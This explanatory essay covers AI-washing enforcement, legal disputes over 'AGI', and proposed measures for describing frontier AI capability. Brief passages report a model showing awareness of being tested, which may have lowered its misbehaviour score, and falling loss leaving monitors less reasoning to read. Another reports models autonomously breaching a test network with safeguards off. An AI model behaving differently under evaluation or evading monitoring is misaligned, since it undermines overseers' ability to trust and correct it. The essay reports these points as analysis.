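AI washing means making misleading claims about whether a product uses AI or what its AI can do. In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply. The case against DoNotPay is the closest of these rulings to a dispute over "human-level" ability. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a chatbot that it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed at the level of a human lawyer and had not hired any lawyers to check its legal work.

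The FTC alleged that DoNotPay's comparison of its service with a human lawyer was unsubstantiated, so it did not have to show that the service was worse than a lawyer. It separately alleged that two more specific claims were false or misleading. One, the FTC explained in letters to members of the public, was that the service could check a small business's website for legal violations using only the owner's email address. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The company may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence.

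This remedy lets a company make a claim once its technology supports it. Today's best models are far better at legal work than DoNotPay's chatbot was in 2021. If the company built a service on one of them, tested it properly against lawyers and found it did as well, the order would not stop it from advertising the result.

| Company and agency | What the company claimed | What the agency alleged | Result |
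|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay, FTC | A "robot lawyer" could replace a human one | No test supported the comparison | $193,000 and notices to past subscribers |
| Workado, FTC | Its tool detected AI-written text with 98% accuracy | Accuracy on ordinary text was 53% | No accuracy claims without evidence |
| Air AI, FTC | Its AI tool worked autonomously and replaced staff | This was deceptive, as were promises about earnings and refunds | Ban on marketing business opportunities |
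| Cox Media Group and two partners, FTC | AI listened to conversations through smart devices to target advertisements | There was no such tool, and the firms resold email lists | $930,000 between them |
| Delphia, SEC | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It did not have that ability | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions, SEC | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 |

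The FTC's August 2025 complaint against Air AI is the closest to current claims about AI agents. DLA Piper's *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025) notes that the complaint challenged the claim that buyers could avoid hiring employees. The settlement the FTC later announced focuses more on promises of substantial earnings and refunds, so the case does not establish how well an AI must work before a company can say it replaces a person.

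The agency has continued to bring such cases since the change of administration. It resolved one against Growth Cave in January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026). On 27 August it finalized its orders against Cox Media Group and the two smaller firms (FTC, 2026). DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts the Cox case as the thirteenth since 2024 and notes that seven of the last eight concerned claims made to other businesses. Fleischaker's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026) counts more than a dozen in 2025 alone, so the two law firms must be counting different things. Even the higher figure is tiny compared with the number of companies that advertise AI.

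Penalties are also limited. When a complaint alleges only deception under the general FTC Act, the FTC has to win an administrative case and then a second case in federal court before it can get money for customers. DLA Piper points out that the FTC avoided this process with Cox because the company agreed to pay in a settlement. A large company with good lawyers might refuse to settle.

On 22 December 2025, the FTC cancelled its order in one of the original five cases (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation*, 2025). The agency had accused Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, of giving its customers the means to deceive people with fake reviews, and Rytr had accepted a ban on offering a review-writing service.

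The Rytr case concerned what customers might do with the company's tool, not an exaggerated claim about its abilities, so setting aside the order doesn't necessarily mean the FTC is retreating from policing AI claims. The tool wrote reviews quickly, as Rytr promised. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners noted that the complaint did not allege that anyone had published the reviews. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had argued that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils and typewriters. The order also states that the FTC will keep acting against companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do, and it cites DoNotPay as an example.

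The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, began its own AI-washing cases in March 2024 with Delphia and Global Predictions, two investment advisers that settled without admitting or denying the findings. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with telling investors that AI was completing purchases when workers were largely doing it by hand. Fleischaker reports that the SEC unit for emerging technologies treats misstatements about AI as a priority, and that shareholders filed several suits of their own in 2026.

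In these AI-washing cases, the product did much less than the seller claimed, or the seller had no evidence for the claim. None of the companies named builds the most advanced models. Their claims were also definite enough to test. Even a "robot lawyer" can be compared with a lawyer, but "AGI" doesn't name an occupation that would allow a similar comparison.

### A lawsuit that asked what AGI is

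Elon Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in a California state court in February 2024, asked the court to decide that GPT-4 was AGI. Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, so if GPT-4 qualified, Microsoft would have no right to it. Musk's complaint relied partly on Microsoft researchers, who had written in 2023 that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete version of AGI.

The court would have had to choose between definitions of AGI that led to different answers. GPT-4 was arguably broad enough to meet Wang and Goertzel's definition, but it was far from outperforming people at most economically valuable work, as OpenAI's Charter requires. A judge would probably have started with the licence and the Charter, because judges interpret an agreement according to what the parties meant. The ruling would have settled the meaning of "AGI" only for those companies.

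Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024, before the court had answered. He sued again in federal court that August, in a case mainly about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose as a charity. A court can decide that without defining AGI. Microsoft and OpenAI have since removed AGI as a trigger from their contract, so a court is less likely to face the question in a dispute over that contract.

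In a contract dispute over a word, a court works out what the two parties agreed it meant. The audience for an advertisement has made no such agreement, so when someone uses "AGI" in public, a regulator cannot look up the audience's definition. This considerably affects what the regulator can prove.

### Three sentences

The legal tests give quite different results for three sentences that an AI company might use. The first two are close to what Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Meta and OpenAI have said. The third simplifies Microsoft's result with MAI-DxO, which Microsoft stated less bluntly.

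| Sentence | Could it be false? | What the speaker would need | Chance of a successful challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AGI has arrived" | Only once somebody fixes a definition | An honestly held opinion, or evidence for the definition that the audience has in mind | Low |
| "We are building superintelligence" | Yes, if no such work is going on | A real research programme | Very low, unless the company adds a date |
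| "Our medical AI is right in 83% of cases" | Yes | A sound study of the kind of case that readers will have in mind | The highest of the three |

Microsoft can substantiate the 83% figure, which comes from a published study. However, the net impression is a problem because a reader would probably picture patients in a clinic, but the cases were simulated. Microsoft could correct that impression by adding about ten words to its sentence. Workado's accuracy claim had a similar problem. According to the FTC, its tool was trained mainly on academic writing, and the advertised accuracy did not hold for ordinary text.

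"We are building superintelligence" describes an ambition, and regulators generally allow companies to state honest ambitions. In another AT&T case, the advertising panel objected to the impression that customers could already connect their phones through satellites. It said AT&T could still make "truthful and non-misleading aspirational claims", according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Review Board Recommends AT&T Discontinue or Modify Supplemental-Coverage-from-Space Claim*. Fleischaker also advises companies that "we are working on" carries different legal risks from a claim in the present tense.

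A deadline can turn a claim about future technology into a concrete promise. Tesla promised on its German page that automatic driving in towns would be available "by the end of the year" (2019). The Munich court that first heard the case treated this as such a promise, and Tesla did not dispute that it had missed the deadline. A company that promised its customers superintelligence by the end of 2027 would run the same risk. Saying that it is "building" superintelligence could also mislead investors if the company knew that the work had stalled and did not disclose this.

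"AGI has arrived" is a present-tense claim that sounds like fact, so it ought to be easier to challenge. But it is also vague, and there are two established ways to treat vague claims, with opposite results. The FTC assumes that "eco-friendly" conveys many specific benefits and asks the seller to support them all. The court in the Papa John's case decided that "better pizza", on its own, conveyed nothing specific and so needed no support. Which approach fits "AGI" depends on whether consumers hear a definite meaning in it.

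A claim that uses a little-known term is generally harder to challenge than the same claim in familiar words. American courts often accept a survey in a false-advertising suit if it finds that an advertisement misled 15% to 20% of its intended audience. Many people do not know what AGI stands for. To take invented figures, suppose that 30% of the audience has some idea what AGI means, and that 40% of those people think it means a machine as good as people at every job. If that is untrue of the product, the advertisement misleads 12% of its audience, which is probably too few. If twice as many people knew the term, the same advertisement would mislead 24%.

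The speaker could also choose a favourable definition afterwards. Calling GPT-6 Astra AGI in Wang and Goertzel's sense is defensible, and a regulator would have to show that the audience had a stricter definition in mind. A court could treat Greg Brockman's statement at the launch briefing as a sincere opinion, because he said he was speaking for himself. Huang's post is even harder to challenge, because it was about another company's model and his chip customers know a great deal about AI.

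### A gap in the law or protected speech?

There is a good case for regulators not penalizing the claim that "AGI has arrived." Whether it is true is a scientific question on which informed people disagree, and an agency that fined one side would in effect be choosing the official definition of AGI. The US Constitution protects contributions to public debate much more strongly than advertising, and does not protect misleading advertising at all. An executive who gives reporters an opinion about the state of AI falls somewhere between the two. Penalties for such remarks could also lead companies to say less about AI, much as fear of greenwashing accusations leads some to say less about their environmental work ("greenhushing").

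The argument for calling it a gap is that companies can profit from the statement without taking responsibility for it. OpenAI, for example, got its headlines about AGI without making the claim on Astra's launch page. A company that publishes a precise figure has to defend it against anyone who reruns the test, but if its chief executive announces a new era, there is no test to rerun. Vagueness had the same advantage in the Vanguard and Nike cases.

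Regulation seems to have a real gap when an inflated capability term is attached to a product on sale. AT&T's "5G Evolution" and Tesla's "Autopilot" were product names, and regulators asked what an ordinary customer would expect from each. They could do the same for an assistant sold as "personal superintelligence". Evidence of those expectations would be harder to collect, and a regulator might reasonably want a survey first, but puffery is a weak defense for a name that describes the product. The legal protection for interviews, essays and predictions seems right to me in principle, and also in practice for most of the cases above.

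Stricter enforcement against product names would still miss much of the harm that term inflation could do, because advertising and securities law protect people who might buy or invest. Someone who dismisses a warning about superintelligence because the word reminds them of a shopping assistant has lost no money, and may have an accurate idea of what the assistant does. The researcher who issued the warning has reason to complain, but consumer law gives the researcher no claim to the word. The ITU came closest to having such a claim, since it had written the standard for "4G". Once carriers were using the term for other networks, the ITU kept the standard under its technical name and accepted their use of "4G".

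## Proposals for terms that keep their meaning

The term "4G" lost its strict meaning, while "IMT-Advanced" kept its own, but hardly any phone customers have heard of "IMT-Advanced". Efforts to fix AI vocabulary face a similar problem, because companies want to use the words people already know. A good term for warnings should meet four criteria, and no proposal so far meets them all. Outsiders should be able to check whether a system qualifies, companies should not be able to game the term easily, lay readers should understand it, and it should track the danger the warning is about.

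### A stricter definition of AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. It measures this by giving an AI versions of the tests psychologists use on people. The tests cover ten broad abilities drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities based on more than a century of test results. The results are combined into a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, released about two and a half years later, scored a little under 60%.

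The definition did not change between those two scores, so the rise reflects better models. It also specifies which humans AI is compared with, which OpenAI's Charter does not. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of competing AGI definitions, rates it highly on both the quality of the tests and the precision of the comparison group. The audit also finds that applying the definition leaves room for discretion. Psychologists did not develop the theory to judge AI, but somebody had to adapt the tests to machines, weight the abilities and decide what counts as passing, and readers need to know how those choices were made.

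A model's overall score depends heavily on how its ability scores are combined. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares models by applying a range of formulas to the same ability scores. As an invented example, suppose a model scores 100% on nine abilities and 10% on long-term memory. The plain average is 91%. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 79%. The harmonic mean, which penalises weak spots more heavily, is 53%. A company and its critic could therefore report very different figures without misstating any test results.

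A lay reader can easily understand "as capable as a well-educated adult", but most well-educated adults are not dangerous and cannot break into a well-defended computer network. A model that can do so would still fail this definition if it forgot what it learned last week, so people who wait for a score of 100% before worrying could wait too long.

### Graded levels

Graded scales such as DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" let people report progress without claiming that a new era has begun, but even specialists can misread them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes the DeepMind paper as placing current systems at "Competent" narrow AI and at no level of genuine AGI, but the DeepMind paper lists ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI". If researchers can misread the scale, newspaper readers are unlikely to interpret it correctly.

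A familiar scale can still measure the wrong thing. Americans know what a category 4 hurricane is, but the categories depend only on wind speed, and most people killed by hurricanes in the United States drown. A scale of general AI ability has the same weakness if the danger comes from one skill.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities, grades danger more directly. A model can reach the top cybersecurity tier, "Critical", by devising and carrying out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Outsiders can test for that, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done so. But OpenAI can change the framework, as it did in 2025 when it stopped tracking persuasion as a category. The term "Critical" also needs explaining, because a customer could easily take it as a verdict on the product when it describes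 what the model can do before OpenAI adds safeguards.

### Toner's proposal to drop the word

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in a 2026 essay that people should stop using "AGI". She compares the concept to a cloud, which looks like a single point from far away. In the early 2000s, when AI meant filtering spam and reading zip codes, the term was a useful way to refer to something much more general. Today's best systems are inside the cloud. They meet some definitions and fall well short of others, so listeners take the word to mean different things. The differences matter because AI has improved very unevenly. If it had improved evenly, a system might have met all the definitions at about the same time.

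Toner thinks "AGI" stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but below human level at most things. People still want a word for the moment when everything changes, and she advises them to name the change they expect.

| Toner's milestone | Why it would matter | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | It could start an intelligence explosion | Only with access to the laboratories |
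| AI as adaptable as people | It could cause massive, permanent job losses | Partly, by watching how it copes with unfamiliar work |
| AI that needs no people for energy, chips or anything else | It could dispense with humans | Yes, but by then a warning would be late |
| AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral concern | People would have to treat it differently | No, because nobody has an agreed test |

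Fully automated research is probably the most useful of these for warnings, because it names a cause that comes before the danger itself. It is also the one companies have begun to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of the company's AI research its own models do, and estimates that Claude led 26% of it in August 2026. Those estimates rely on ratings by Anthropic's models. The company plans to let independent evaluators inside to monitor the figures, which would make the milestone much easier to trust.

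For people who only want to say that AI has a long way left to go, Toner suggests "AI that's far more capable than what we have today". The phrase is easy to understand, but its meaning changes over time, and a sentence written in 2026 will mean something else to someone who reads it in 2029. "More powerful than GPT-4" had a similar problem, since it came to cover ordinary products.

Toner also passes on a complaint from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, that phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" make people's "eyes glaze over" and that different people interpret them very differently. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use strict definitions to preserve the meaning of capability terms, since such definitions consist largely of these phrases. Toner suggests describing vivid outcomes instead, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year, or all humans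 being dead. These descriptions are hard to stretch, and companies are unlikely to use them as product names. They are limited as warnings, because readers still have to be persuaded that today's AI leads to such outcomes.

### Naming what a system can do

"Can break into a hardened company network unaided" describes a single ability, and the evidence for it is recent. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. In earlier tests AISI had left a weak route for the models to find, but this time it left none. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

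GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its attempts that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

This kind of claim is easy to check because it comes from a tester who isn't selling the model and includes the number of attempts and the outcome. A sceptic can point out, for example, that twelve successes in twelve attempts are still compatible with a true success rate of about 78%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The institute hasn't yet tested other companies' models on this network, so nobody can use the result to rank OpenAI against its rivals.

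The test conditions matter as much as the score. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and that no security team was watching the network, which was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute intended, although they had no login credentials. The models were "unaided" in that no human helped them, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold. The institute still regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because its test measures only what the models managed in this setting.

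Qualifications like these get lost quickly. The "five hours" in Constantin's headline is GPT-6.2 Astra's best run, which took a third of the median time. Thesis9 adds that some coverage said the model did in five hours what took humans five months, when the institute had spent those five months building the network. "Hardened" can also be used loosely. The institute's report uses it for a network with many standard defences and no planted weakness, but a company testing its own product could call almost anything hardened.

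Still, a description of this kind can get officials to act. The NCSC responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), and Constantin reports that it told organisations to act now. The agency could advise companies to look at their defences without first deciding whether Astra was AGI.

Facts about specific abilities go out of date. In April 2026, it was notable that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, but by December this was old news. Campaigners who rely on such facts have to keep replacing them, although the sequence of facts also helps show how fast AI is improving.

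A larger gap is that breaking into networks is only one danger. Someone who fears that AI will escape human control could list hacking, deception and self-copying, but a model might do all of these on request without ever turning on anyone. The list describes what a system could do if it tried, or if a user asked it to. "Superintelligence" at least points to the situation campaigners have in mind, in which nobody could stop a system that turned on people.

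### Counting operations

Lawmakers have mostly used a number instead of a term to define the most advanced models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26 operations of training computation, or a hundred million billion billion calculations. A company can't argue about what a number means, and until recently computation was a fair guide to ability.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025), Caputo warned that laws were assuming AI would become more capable through more pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, just as companies were turning to other methods. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic confirmed that the threshold of 10^26 training operations misses capable models. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fell below that figure, including some that advanced the state of the art. According to IT之家's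 *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the threshold alone had already left the break-in at Hugging Face outside the rules. Since June Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead, the figure the EU's AI Act uses. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

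"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates such figures from public information, points out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10^26. He had previously guessed that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, used about three times the threshold, and the disclosure led him to lower his estimates. Companies normally keep these figures secret, so even skilled outsiders can be wrong about whether a model exceeds the threshold.

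Lowering the threshold would help for a while. But if training methods keep improving, the same amount of computation will produce a more capable model each year, and the threshold will have to be lowered again. Unlike an inflated term, "10^26 operations" keeps its meaning, but it gradually stops indicating how dangerous a model is.

### Perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that laboratories compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage and, at each step, assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. The "loss" is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and a lower value means better prediction.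 If a model always gives the right token a probability of a quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is attractive because it improves along with a wide range of abilities and doesn't reach a maximum the way benchmark scores do. Laboratories can also measure it before the later stages of training.

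Outsiders can't yet check OpenAI's figures. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, note that OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase, which other laboratories don't have. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.761 and Claude Fable 5.2's is 0.237, but the difference doesn't show which model is better, because the companies used different text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the score also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared set of test text.

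Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The post published Anthropic's loss figures and praised loss as a research tool, but argued that it would make a poor limit because it measures a model after pretraining. That leaves out the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. A detailed account of the post in a Chinese technology publication, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

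| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.9 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was clearly more capable. Lorica (2026) highlights the same comparison between GPT-4o and o3 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. The relationship between loss and capability has also changed over time. Cotra and colleagues found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, but the capability index has not sped up nearly as much.

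Perplexity is also easy to game, because a company under such a limit would want its model to look worse at predicting text. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would give zero probability to every word containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite even though it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that, but Kaplan's examples are subtler, such as changing the last part of the training schedule or measuring the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers don't pay for low perplexity, so a company loses almost nothing by making its model's perplexity look worse. To make the model look worse on a capability index, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

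Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining would push laboratories to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. He offers some evidence that stronger pretraining goes with better behaviour. In Anthropic's automated tests, the misbehaviour score fell steadily with model size, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the company's smallest current model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, its largest. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may partly explain its lower score. Kaplan treats the result as preliminary.

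Perplexity does track a real danger. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this and thinks better monitoring models can make up for it. Larsen and colleagues would still adopt perplexity limits, with an independent referee, because companies could amend a flawed shared standard later and would probably notice blatant cheating. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

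Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, whereas each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Anthropic's strongest internal model scores 186.3, which is 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, and Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points above Fable 5. 机器之心 concludes that the newer jump is bigger. If Lewis is right, the point differences do not support that conclusion, because a point near the top of the scale may represent more or less progress than a point lower down.

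None of these numbers would help in a newspaper. Many readers who have heard the word "perplexity" will think of the AI search company. The numbers could be used in a law or an agreement between laboratories, which only specialists need to understand, but public warnings would still need clearer words.

### What happened to "molecular manufacturing"

After "nanotechnology" came to be used for products such as sunscreen, Drexler adopted a new name, "molecular manufacturing", for the machines he had originally described. The new term kept its meaning, and companies did not put it on consumer products. But molecular manufacturing was not included in the study that Congress ordered, and it had received no federal research money by 2009.

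The new name was not the only reason the audience was lost, since the machines never arrived. But other replacement terms can be expected to lose their audience too. Companies borrow words that impress people, and a term too dull or technical for a marketing department to want will probably be too dull for the public to remember. "IMT-Advanced" also failed to catch on with the public. "Transformative AI" has kept a fairly stable meaning among researchers, but few people outside the field would recognise it.

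### The case for keeping "superintelligence"

Toner would keep "superintelligence" for now. It is also a fuzzy term, but she thinks it is still far enough from existing AI for people to know roughly which direction a speaker means, as "AGI" was twenty years ago. A commenter on her essay was less hopeful and thought misleading definitions of the term were already beginning to spread.

The word "superintelligence" appears in the call for a ban, the bills in Congress, Trump's speech to the United Nations and, as "super intelligence", in the title of the White House accord under which laboratories agreed to improve safety standards. People therefore probably know the word, although nobody seems to have measured how many do. If campaigners gave it up now, they would have to teach the public a new term while their earlier letters and bills still used the old one. They would also leave companies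 to define the old term.

The term also describes campaigners' central worry, an AI so much more capable than people that nobody could correct it, more precisely than the alternatives do. "Frontier AI" refers to whatever is best this year, "AI agent" includes software that books restaurants, and a list of dangerous abilities describes systems that already exist. These alternatives can broaden in meaning too. "Robot lawyer" was quite specific, but it was still applied to a chatbot that nobody had tested against a lawyer.

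However, "superintelligence" now also refers to Meta's recipe planner, and a strict definition only helps readers who see it. The EU's rule for green claims requires the explanation to appear in the same place as the word. This would be a sensible habit for anyone issuing a warning, but it doesn't stop others from quoting the warning without the definition, as Sanders's data centre bill did with the call for a prohibition. A warning that describes a specific ability holds up better when quoted, because a journalist can't remove the description without removing the claim.

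### One warning, written three ways

Suppose a researcher wants to warn the public about the most advanced AI in December 2026.

| Version | The warning | What a reader could check |
|---|---|---|
| Loose term | "Superintelligence is almost here, and we are not ready." | Nothing, until somebody says what the word means and when "almost" runs out |
| Defined term | "Companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best people at virtually everything. Nobody knows how to control such a system." | That companies state this aim, and whether any of them has published a convincing method of control |
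| Specific ability | "In November an AI model broke through the defences of a simulated company network in 12 attempts out of 12. No human helped it. It started with some inside access, its safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network. In April, beating a much weaker network was a first." | The number of attempts, the conditions and the earlier result, all in the AI Security Institute's reports |

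Loosely worded warnings about superintelligence are the easiest to remember but also the easiest to dismiss. A reader who thinks the term means an assistant that orders groceries will not see what there is to prepare for. A company trying to impress investors could also use the same wording.

Readers of the defined version know what the researcher is talking about, though "virtually everything" may not hold their full attention. They can confirm the part about companies' aims from company announcements. The part about control is a negative claim, so nobody can prove it with a single document, but one good counterexample would refute it. Readers still can't learn from the definition whether such a system is two years away or fifty, which is probably what most of them want to know.

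The specific version is much longer, and someone could check every sentence in it and find any errors. A company's head of security could act on it the same day. However, it gives hardly any support for a ban on superintelligence, because it does not explain how to get from a network in a simulation to a system that nobody can switch off. A researcher who wants the ban would need to add the defined version and say which part is a test result and which is a forecast.
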